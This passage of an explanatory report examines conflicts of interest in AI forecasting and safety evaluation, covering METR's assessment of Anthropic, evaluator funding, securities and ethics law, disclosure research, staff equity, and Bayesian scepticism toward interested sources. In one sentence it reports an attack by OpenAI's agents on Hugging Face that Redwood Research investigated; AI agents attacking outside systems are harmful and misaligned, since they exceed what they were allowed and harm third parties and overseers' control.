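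But the finding hurt Anthropic less than it seems, because investors may like a company whose research is speeding up, even if regulators don't. METR's handling of the evidence is more reassuring than the headline. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. It relied mainly on benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and estimated that the true acceleration was between 1.3 and 3 times.

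Outsiders can't check all of this. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may be true, but the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgement at the point where people doubt its independence.

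In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the social media study, makes a broader criticism that doesn't depend on the path of any single donation. He looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, and argues that all but a few belong to one network. In this network, wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if oil companies had evaluators like these. He also quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest, whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

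He could, for example, point to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these connections had influenced any grants.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone else could do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety engineer with experience in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. That explains the staff links quite well, but it is a weaker defence of the funding, because governments and unrelated foundations can provide money without knowing anything about AI. Replacing METR with a conventional firm may not help. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture has a separate business relationship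 with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products.

Bak-Coleman's criticism is the stronger of the two. Many reasonable people would trust METR somewhat less after reading its donor list and disclosures, which is enough for METR to fail the test it set itself. No finding by METR could count against Bass's version. If METR reassures the public about Anthropic, he can say it is protecting the shares, and if it raises the alarm, he can say it is feeding the fear that gets evaluators funded. His theory therefore doesn't help readers decide which findings to believe.

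### What to check in a report

**Could a stranger redo the work?** Readers can check whether a paper provides its data, its method and a list of what had to be left out. Secrecy can be legitimate, as with FrontierMath, where published problems would soon end up in models' training data. In that case, it matters who else has seen the answers. It also matters how long the researchers had. The non-profit SecureBio got four business days to test the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model, although under a standard adopted by several evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

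**Who chose the question and the method?** Suppose five equally reasonable ways of extending a trend give five dates for AGI, scattered at random around the best estimate with a standard deviation of three years. A researcher who always publishes the earliest date will be about three and a half years too early on average, even though he can defend every step. It therefore helps to ask what the other methods would have shown. It also helps if authors list the weaknesses of their own case. In one experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein describe, having negotiators do this cut the share of negotiations that failed from 35% to 4%.

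**Has the group published results that hurt its funders?** SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Tallinn. It consistently ranks Anthropic first, which looks suspicious, but it has also lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. One unwelcome result proves little, since even a biased group can publish one now and then without doing its funder much harm. A series of them is better evidence, provided they really hurt the funder.

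**Has anyone with different financial interests checked it?** Two evaluators with the same donors don't provide two independent opinions. AI companies also choose who reviews them, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes. Agreement among those reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When nobody neutral has access, it helps to find a reviewer with the opposite stake. For example, OpenAI has an incentive to find mistakes in a flattering report about Anthropic, as a short seller does in Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

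## Checking rules and safeguards

US laws on conflicts of interest in finance and government protect advisers' clients, people who trade in a market and the integrity of public office. None of these laws protects the public from an investor who profits when AI develops faster than is safe.

### What an adviser owes, and to whom

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, investment advisers are fiduciaries and must put their clients' interests before their own. They must take care over their advice, and either avoid conflicts of interest or explain them well enough for clients to accept them knowingly.

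The leading case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. Capital Gains sold a monthly report on shares to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares in a company, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own when the price rose a few days later. The Court ruled that the SEC could make the firm disclose such trades without proving that the firm intended harm or that any subscriber had lost money. The Court reasoned that Congress wanted to expose any interest that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". The law has therefore taken self-serving bias into account for more than sixty years, but only in advice to clients.

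A hedge fund adviser's client is the fund itself, as a federal appeals court ruled in 2006, and a separate SEC rule forbids misleading the fund's investors. Aschenbrenner therefore owes loyalty to his fund and honesty to the people who invest in it. He owes no such loyalty to readers of his essay or to officials who ask for his opinion. If slower AI progress would be safer for everyone but would cost the fund $1 billion, his duty as a manager is to the fund. (This doesn't oblige him to oppose a slowdown in public.)

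Publishers have even more freedom. The SEC cancelled Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after several criminal convictions, including one for taking a client's money, but he went on publishing his investment newsletter. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that he could, because the Act exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation, and Lowe gave all his readers the same advice. The Court noted that there was no suggestion he was promoting shares he owned, so the exemption may not cover publishers who promote their own holdings. The general ban on securities fraud applies to publishers either way.

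A fund manager who owns shares in a data-centre company breaks his duty to his client if he has the fund buy them from him without telling its investors or getting consent. If he urges the public to buy the shares while secretly planning to sell, he may be committing fraud. But he breaks no securities law by telling the public that AGI will arrive by 2027 and that the government should help build data centres faster, provided he believes it. He can also meet officials now and then without registering as a lobbyist, because the law generally requires registration only from people who are paid to lobby and who spend at least a fifth of their time working for a given client or employer on lobbying.

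### Inside information and a marriage

Section 204A of the Advisers Act requires advisers to write and enforce policies to prevent the misuse of material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that would matter to an investor. The SEC can penalise weak policies without proving that anyone traded on such facts. In 2020, the investment firm Ares Management paid $1 million to settle such a case, which arose because one of its employees sat on the board of a company whose shares Ares was buying.

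Situational Awareness clearly needs such policies. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and Anthropic is the fund's largest position. The fund first invested in Anthropic in February 2025, when it was valued at a little over $60 billion, according to wallstreet-online's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO*. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the top of the price range for its November listing.

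Neither the marriage nor the stake is evidence of wrongdoing. Both spouses can legally keep their jobs, and the fund can legally keep its shares. But an SEC rule presumes that someone who learns inside information from a spouse has a duty to keep it confidential, so trading on it would normally be illegal.

Wallstreet-online, citing Business Insider, reports that experts advise the fund to get advance approval for every trade in Anthropic shares. That is sensible but too narrow, because it leaves out shares in Anthropic's suppliers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's listing document, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anyone who knew that Anthropic was about to move some of that money from one supplier to another could profit by trading the suppliers' shares.

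Using inside information about one company to trade another's shares can also be illegal. In 2024, a federal jury in California found against Matthew Panuwat, a drug company employee who had learned that a larger company was about to buy his employer. He bought options on a similar drug company and made about $107,000 when its shares rose. Situational Awareness mostly trades companies that supply AI with chips, power and data centres, so an adequate barrier would have to cover much of its listed portfolio. The barrier would also be hard to enforce. It would depend heavily on two people not discussing work at home, because the fund's compliance officer doesn't know Anthropic's plans and Anthropic's lawyers don't see the fund's trades.

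The conflict also affects Anthropic. Dina notes that the fund needed the company's approval when it tried to sell some of its Anthropic shares in late July, days before the wedding. Recusal, or staying out of a decision that affects one's own interests, would have kept Balwit out of any decision about that sale. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had such an arrangement.

Neither firm appears to have publicly discussed recusal or information barriers between them. Roytburg asked both for comment at the time of the wedding, and neither responded. They may still have safeguards, because Section 204A requires the fund to have written policies and companies rarely publish such details. Two public documents are worth checking: the brochure that registered advisers file with Form ADV, which must describe their code of ethics, and Anthropic's listing document. The listing document could easily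 omit the matter. Companies must disclose certain dealings with directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their close families, but a chief of staff may not count as an executive officer, and the fund owns far less than 5% of Anthropic.

Anthropic takes leaks seriously. Before its listing, it told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four bankers on the deal (Khaleej Times, *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*, 2026). One person involved said the banks found a way around the limit.

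Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, publicly addressed his conflict of interest when he took a new role before joining the company. He said the role would give him no authority over grants, acknowledged his exposure to AI equity, and left people to decide how to weigh his analysis. He added that most of what he advocated would probably lower the value of that equity. Outsiders can see from his statement which decisions he had given up, though it doesn't remove his conflict.

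### The SEC's inquiry

In August 2026, the SEC sent subpoenas (legal demands for information) to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The agency is examining the timing of the trades that triggered the July margin calls and the fund's communications with these lenders about leverage, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026). The SEC also told the banks to preserve any information they hold on the fund, according to Dina's *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (2026).

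Situational Awareness replied that regulators could be expected to look closely at funds with a high profile, large returns or dramatic losses. It said it would "cooperate to the fullest extent with any regulatory request". The SEC has not publicly accused the fund or the banks of anything, and many inquiries end without a case. As of late November, no enforcement action appears to have followed.

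The SEC's inquiry may still give outsiders useful information, such as an official account of how much the fund borrowed. But it concerns risks to investors, lenders and the market. Even if the SEC found nothing wrong with the fund's borrowing, the fund would have the same interest in faster AI.

### Officials and waivers

Executive branch officials face a stricter rule. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, it is a crime for them to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of their spouse or minor children. If Aschenbrenner were such an official, any Anthropic shares his wife owns would count as his.

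The rule has large gaps. A broad plan for the whole economy usually isn't a particular matter, though a regulation aimed at chip makers or a decision about one company's export licence is. The rule doesn't cover the president, the vice-president or members of Congress. It binds the official who receives advice, so a private investor who visits him has no duty under it.

Officials can also get a waiver if whoever appointed them decides their financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received two. According to the first, which covered cryptocurrency, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of related holdings, including at least $85 million of his own. The second covered AI and also relied on sales he had made or begun.

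In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. A spokeswoman said that the conflict-of-interest story was false, that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. The count alone doesn't show how serious any conflict is, because one big stake can matter more than hundreds of tiny ones. The newspaper also found that his public filings didn't give the value of the investments he had kept. The test for a waiver depends on the size of the interest, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House applied it properly.

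The sales were a sacrifice, though. Full-time officials can defer the tax on assets they sell to comply with the ethics rules, but Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary category that doesn't qualify for the deferral.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Most of these rules rely on disclosure, which takes little effort and doesn't stop anyone from doing their job. But it can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, some students saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed how much money was in them, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, and others when the guesses were high.

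| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the guessers knew about the conflict, they trusted the advice less and guessed about $6.00 below the suggestion instead of $3.35. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses were still $1.33 higher than without disclosure. As a result, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less.

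The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Both explanations could apply to an investor who mentions his fund at the start of an interview and then makes an extreme forecast. Readers of that forecast could make the same mistake as the guessers, who knew about the bias but corrected for too little of it.

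However, the advisers in the experiment had no reputation to lose, while a forecaster who names a date for AGI will face questions when that date passes. Church and Kuang (2009) found in a similar experiment that disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers were more likely to avoid the conflict if they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. This is probably the best argument for disclosure rules in AI policy, because a think tank that has to name its donors publicly may turn down a gift it would have accepted in private.

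Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after he revealed a conflict of interest but were more likely to follow his advice, partly because they didn't want to seem to accuse him of bias. The effect weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. An official meeting Aschenbrenner in person might feel a lot of this pressure, though someone reading his essay alone feels little. She would do better to have her staff list his holdings before the meeting and to decide after he has left.

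### Whether safety staff should own shares

Divestment, which means selling or refusing the asset, removes the financial interest but can require giving up a lot of money. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving to Anthropic to work on Claude's character. He planned to accept equity in the company. A critic replied that someone who evaluates an AI system should first make sure he won't lose a huge sum if he finds it unsafe.

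Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could bias safety evaluations and let a person benefit from a choice that is bad for the world. He thought refusing the shares would do much to solve this, though employees who depend on a salary may still avoid annoying their bosses. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money casually. He wanted some of it for donations and some for security, family and the freedom to choose his later work. He decided to accept the shares for now, to live so that he could cope with leaving or with the shares losing value, and to reconsider if his role changed.

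This answer is candid, but it is a weak safeguard because Carlsmith himself decides when the conflict has become too serious, and by then he may have more to lose.

An Anthropic employee defended taking equity on different grounds. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity, and said he never noticed its value affecting what he argued for inside the company. Others replied that people often don't notice their own biases, as the bargaining experiments also suggest. His better argument was that friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job distort his thinking far more than shares do. That may well be true, but shares are much easier to give up than friends, and his argument is a reason to deal with those other influences as well.

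Pledging equity to charity reduces an employee's personal interest in the share price but can leave him with a larger charitable one. According to this employee, Anthropic matches early employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $1 million of equity who pledges half of it therefore directs $2 million to charity, and charities would receive none of that if he refused the shares. But if a safety decision then lowers the share price by 10%, he loses $50,000 and his charities lose $200,000, assuming the company's contribution is also in shares.

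He replied that his colleagues hold far more equity that will go to causes he supports, so he would want Anthropic to succeed even if he had no shares. He has a point. One employee's refusal of equity removes his personal stake but hardly changes his hopes for the company's wealth.

Some participants also thought that a warning is more persuasive when it costs the speaker money. Colleagues may listen more to an employee who tells them that a delay would hurt his shares as much as theirs than to one who has nothing to lose. This works less well outside the company, because the public often can't tell which statements help the share price. Many people believe that AI companies warn of extinction to impress investors.

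Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over the dangers of AI in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His decision answers the charge that he was promoting the company for money, but it doesn't show that his warnings are correct. He also can no longer argue for caution inside Anthropic, as he could have if he had refused the shares and stayed.

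If only conscientious employees refuse equity, safety staff will earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some good researchers will choose the better-paid work. A company can avoid this by paying safety evaluators the same total amount in cash. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. If it had 200 such employees (an invented number) and replaced $1 million of equity a year for each, it would spend $200 million a year, or about 0.15% of that cash. Paying in cash looks better than either side's position in the debate, at least for people who decide whether a model is safe to release. Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, employees will also be able to sell their shares once the initial restrictions expire, so keeping the shares will be harder to defend.

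### Outside directors and the other safeguards

A company can also give people without a financial stake some power over those who have one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of its board. But before the listing, Anthropic created a single share that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the vote on anything put to shareholders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no expiry date, and if the founders can't agree, its votes are split in proportion to everyone else's.

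The trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders control shareholder votes. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders may use their votes to resist investors who want faster AI development, which would make the arrangement good for safety. It would still depend on the judgement of seven people who own a great deal of Anthropic.

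Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Of these rules, this one comes closest to protecting the public. However, under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast cannot.

The table also includes blind trusts, in which an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling him what they are.

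| Safeguard | What it can prevent | How it fails | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers mistake an interested party for a neutral one | Readers correct too little, and the adviser may exaggerate more | Epoch AI's list of gifts |
| Recusal | A person decides something that affects his own money | He can still influence colleagues, and AI may affect every part of his job | Karnofsky's role without authority over grants |
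| Divestment | A person gains or loses money from his own decision | Loyalties and relatives' shares remain, and good people may refuse the job | Coxon's resignation before his equity vested |
| Blind trust | An official favours companies he knows he owns | He remembers what he put in until the trustee sells it, and private shares are hard to sell | No prominent case |
| Outside directors | Executives approve plans that enrich themselves | Insiders may outvote or replace them, or keep information from them | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

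Some of these safeguards can't work for Situational Awareness. Selling its AI holdings would defeat the fund's purpose, and a manager can't be kept from knowing about investments he chooses. Outside directors could limit its borrowing, but they would answer to the fund, not the public.

The remaining safeguards are disclosure and recusal. Aschenbrenner could tell officials what the fund holds, including its private stakes and short positions, before he advises them. He could also decline to advise on decisions that would move the price of shares it holds, such as an export rule for chips or a permit for a data centre. No law requires him to do either, but an official can make both a condition of meeting him.

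## Deciding how sceptical to be

Bayes' rule, which helped to weigh Aschenbrenner's refusal of OpenAI equity, can also put a number on Messinger's default scepticism, the discount for having a stake. (The probabilities in the examples are invented.)

### The size of the discount

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that delaying AI development would be disastrous. A disinterested expert warns of disaster 80% of the time if the warning is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The expert is four times as likely to give the warning when it is true, so hearing it raises the official's estimate to 80%.

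An investor who profits from faster AI might make a particular claim 95% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. He is then only about 1.6 times as likely to make the claim when it is true, so hearing it from him should raise a reader's confidence in it only from 50% to about 61%. This holds even though he may be sincere.

Most of the discount comes from the 60%, which is how often he would say it even if it were false.

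| How often the investor says it when it is false | Official's belief after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 79% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 51% |

Nobody has measured this figure for AI investors. In medicine, sponsored studies report favourable results 1.27 times as often as others. Raising the expert's 20% by that factor gives about 25%, the figure in the first row, which implies almost no discount. But interviews and essays about AI policy don't have to follow a protocol as drug trials do, so a higher figure is reasonable for them. A lower figure is reasonable for beliefs the investor held before he owned any AI investments.

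*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a psychological model of how people respond to testimony, considers the direction of a source's bias, the strength of that bias, and the source's expertise. Readers who have just learned about a conflict of interest easily forget expertise. A disinterested amateur who is right 60% of the time would raise the official's confidence from 50% to 60%, slightly less than the investor does, so she gains nothing by replacing a biased expert with a neutral person who knows little.

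She could also ask more investors. If three of them had reached the same view independently, their agreement would move her estimate to 80%, the same as the word of one disinterested expert. But investors who own the same shares and have read the same essay are not independent, and an investor who only repeats another's view adds no evidence.

### Statements against interest

The investor's bias makes his usual message less convincing, but it makes a statement against his interest more convincing. Suppose the official asks him whether a delay would be disastrous and makes him answer yes or no. On the figures above, he says no 5% of the time when it would be disastrous and 40% of the time when it wouldn't. If he says no, her belief that a delay would be disastrous should fall from 50% to 11%. The same answer from the disinterested expert would lower it only to 20%.

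This works only if the statement actually hurts his interests. Suppose someone who owns AI shares warns that AI could be catastrophic. A reader who thinks the warning hurts the shares would use the 40% and 5% figures and raise her estimate from 50% to 89%. If the warning actually helps the shares, because investors hear that the technology is powerful, the right figures are 95% and 60%, and she should raise it only to 61%. If she can't tell and gives each possibility an even chance, she should end up at about 68%, which is lower than if the neutral expert had given the warning.

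Anthropic's listing shows how hard it can be to tell whether a warning helps or hurts the company that gives it. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had originally expected (CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*). The warning may not have raised the price, since US companies have to list their main risks in such documents. But it did not deter buyers, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic was sacrificing anything.

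Calls for a slowdown are more likely to cost the speaker money. In November, NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) still listed Amodei's and Altman's calls, made two months earlier, among the reasons investors were worried about AI shares. An investor who owns shares in chip makers is therefore speaking against their own interest when they call for a slowdown. This is less clear for an AI company, which may gain from rules that hold back its rivals.

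The direction of the bias can also depend on which company a statement is about. Redwood Research, a non-profit, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving had awarded it about $36 million the previous November, and the foundation of Coefficient's main backers owns Anthropic shares. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of AI companies. This is a fair worry about the future, but the funding doesn't suggest that Redwood went easy on OpenAI, which is Anthropic's main rival. A holder of Anthropic shares would, if anything, prefer a harsh report, unless the scandal led to rules that hurt both companies.

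Admissions of error need the same check. In his November letter, Aschenbrenner wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. His investors already knew about the July loss, so admitting it did him little harm. He blamed the borrowing and kept the forecast the fund is built on. In the same letter, he called the current opportunities the most promising in the fund's history, while he was considering raising new money. It would have been much stronger evidence of candour if he had written that AI companies may take years longer than he thought to earn back their spending.

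### Claims, advice and power

A conflict of interest should matter least when a reader is deciding whether to believe an interested party's factual claim, more when deciding whether to follow its advice, and most when deciding whether to let it make decisions for other people.

Aschenbrenner also makes a checkable claim in his letter, that Anthropic, his fund's largest position, is "shockingly cheap". Traders call this talking one's book, which means promoting a view that raises the value of what one already owns. According to IBTimes UK, the fund projects that Anthropic's annualised revenue will be between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Analysts expect full-year revenue of $54.7 billion in 2026 and $130 billion in 2027.

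These figures measure different things, but they can be roughly converted. If revenue starts 2027 at an annual rate of $54.7 billion and grows by a constant percentage each month to a rate of $420 billion at the end of the year, the total for the year is about $180 billion. If the final rate is $1.2 trillion, the total is about $370 billion. So even the fund's cautious scenario is well above what analysts expect. Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, and these will show who was closer, whatever Aschenbrenner's motives were. Until then, his stake matters mainly to people considering buying the shares.

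Advice is harder to check. "The government should help build data centres faster" combines facts with guesses about China and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Bias can enter at each step, and no quarterly report will show whether the advice was right. Mistakes also do more harm. An official who wants to be 75% sure before she supports a law that is hard to repeal could rely on the disinterested expert's word. The investor's word, at 61%, falls short of that threshold but could still be a reason to look for better evidence.

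Good disclosure lets a reader discount some advice and not the rest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which follows the conflict-of-interest rules of the research organisation RAND, discloses that three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The paper names the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, such as auditing standards for AI companies. The reader can examine those more closely and treat the others normally.

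An investor's power is a problem even if he is unbiased. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, which models how voters respond to candidates, treats credibility as a combination of expertise (the ability to give accurate information) and trustworthiness (the intention to do so). An investor could have both and still make choices that are bad for everyone else. The public could agree with him about every probability and still want AI to develop more slowly, because it would share the danger but not most of the profit.

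People can also ignore a claim or reject advice, but they can't easily undo a decision someone else has made for them, and they may never have agreed to let that person make it. Safety funders have this kind of power too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that philanthropic funders are not democratically accountable, and that institutions that depend on them have to answer to their priorities and views. Their power is weaker than a regulator's, because a research group can look for another donor, but in a small field there may not be one.

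The opposing view is that an author's motive has no bearing on the merits of an argument. Logic textbooks call it a fallacy to reject an argument because of who makes it. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true whether or not the author owns Nvidia shares. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI spending was right even though he was raising money for a fund.

This view is right about any argument that a reader can check in full, because she no longer relies on the author's word and should apply no discount. But few arguments about AI are like that. An author's stake can affect which evidence they include and which objections they answer, and the reader usually can't see what was left out. This view also isn't a reason to give anyone power, since an official can accept an investor's whole argument and still keep the decision for herself.

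### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to dismiss a claim because of its source. In the example above, this means staying at 50% when the evidence supports 61%. The difference is small for one claim, but someone who ignores every interested party will miss most of what insiders know about AI, because nearly all insiders have a stake in it.

Many people also apply the test only to their opponents. Critics of AI safety groups study METR's donors but not the investments of the people who fund campaigns against AI laws. The safety movement is tempted to do the same. Anthropic's founders have pledged money worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and charities close to effective altruism hope for some of it. Some members of the movement have warned that this could make their colleagues too gentle with Anthropic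 and too hard on OpenAI. A useful check is to swap the company names. Someone who would distrust an OpenAI shareholder's report on OpenAI should be just as wary of an Anthropic shareholder's report on Anthropic.

A group that owns no AI shares can still warrant scepticism, because status and ideology can bias its claims too. Readers tend to forget these because money is easier to count. A researcher who has warned about AI for fifteen years would lose standing if it turned out to be harmless, as would a forecaster who promised AGI by 2027 if it didn't arrive. *Signals in the Noise* notes that the donors who pay for AI safety work are not ideologically neutral and bring their own assumptions about the nature and timing of the danger. It adds that they are concentrated in the United States, which may steer the groups they fund towards American concerns.

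Counting one bias twice is harder to notice. Suppose a reader learns that an author picked the earliest of five possible AGI dates, and moves the forecast three and a half years later to allow for this. That already corrects for much of the effect his stake could have had, so discounting the forecast again because he runs a fund would be too much. The error can also be circular. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people revise their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is. This can be sensible, since a stream of absurd claims suggests a bad source. But someone who decides that Aschenbrenner must be biased because he predicts AGI by 2027, and then rejects the prediction because he is biased, is counting a single doubt about the prediction twice.

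Silence is weak evidence of guilt. Buchwald (2026) reports in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* that the fund did not respond when CNN asked for comment in the week it nearly collapsed. If a fund with something to hide stays silent 90% of the time in such a week and an innocent one 80% of the time, silence should raise a reader's suspicion from 50% to only 53%. Silence is stronger evidence when answering would be easy and most others do answer, as when a think tank refuses to name any of its donors.

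### Two assessments

Jaan Tallinn is a good comparison for Situational Awareness because he funds AI safety and owns Anthropic shares. CzechCrunch, citing Forbes, reports that he invested about $60 million in the company and owns an estimated 1.15% of it. At the listing price, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about three quarters of his estimated wealth, although NDTV Profit notes that the exact size of the stake isn't public. He cannot sell until a waiting period ends.

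Tallinn has been open about the tension. He told the Wall Street Journal that it was great to have a safety-focused company but that funding it was also "proliferation". In 2023 he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and that this plan had failed, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. That admission goes against his interest because it undermines his reason for investing.

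His support for a pause is harder to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a pause on models more powerful than OpenAI's best. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, so the pause might have helped it catch up. But he had feared AI since about 2008, long before Anthropic existed, so his shares can't explain that fear.

(Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would score lower on stake, since their shares belong to a foundation. The safeguards at Coefficient Giving, which they mainly fund, cover a different risk. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* makes staff who investigate grants declare their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and can require them to step aside. The public summary says nothing about what the donors own.)

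The scores run from 0 (no reason for extra scepticism) to 3 (a strong reason). A question mark means an important fact is missing.

| Test | Situational Awareness | What would change it | Jaan Tallinn | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 3: about $10bn in assets, mostly private AI holdings | The owners give their shares of the profit to charity | 3?: about $15.6bn, exact size not public | He donates or sells most of the shares |
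| Direction | 3: gains from fast AI, and has closed its short positions | Large holdings that gain from a delay | 2: the shares gain from fast AI, but he has long feared it | Evidence that he expects a pause to help Anthropic |
| Influence | 2?: access to officials and new money for start-ups, but no decision traced to it | A law or an export rule that follows its founder's advice | 2?: early money for Anthropic and grants to many safety groups | Proof that he swayed Anthropic or a grantee's findings |
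| Record | 2?: its founder refused about $1m, but no known public position has cost the fund money | He changes a major forecast at the fund's expense, or the SEC finds misconduct | 1: years of large grants, some for work that could hurt his shares | He stops funding such work as his stake grows |
| Openness | 2: files what the law requires, but publishes no research | It publishes its private holdings and its forecasts | 1: discusses the conflict openly, but about half of his giving is unlisted | He publishes his exact stake and all his grants |
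| Safeguards | 3?: no known rule on when its founder should not advise officials | A public recusal policy | 2?: no binding pledge, and unclear whether he steps back from grants to Anthropic's evaluators | A binding schedule for donations, or a recusal policy |

The scores should not be added into one total, because they matter for different judgments. Record and openness matter most when judging factual claims, stake and direction when judging advice, and influence and safeguards when deciding how much power to give someone. Aschenbrenner's figures on chips and electricity therefore need only a modest discount where he shows his working. His view on whether AI should slow down needs a large discount, close to the one in the example that ended at 61%. An official should not let him help decide on an export rule for chips.

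How much to doubt Tallinn depends more on what he is talking about. His shares give little reason to doubt his warnings about AI, but they are a good reason to doubt him if he says that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. He also has power through choosing which evaluators to fund, and that choice needs a recusal rule however sincere he is.
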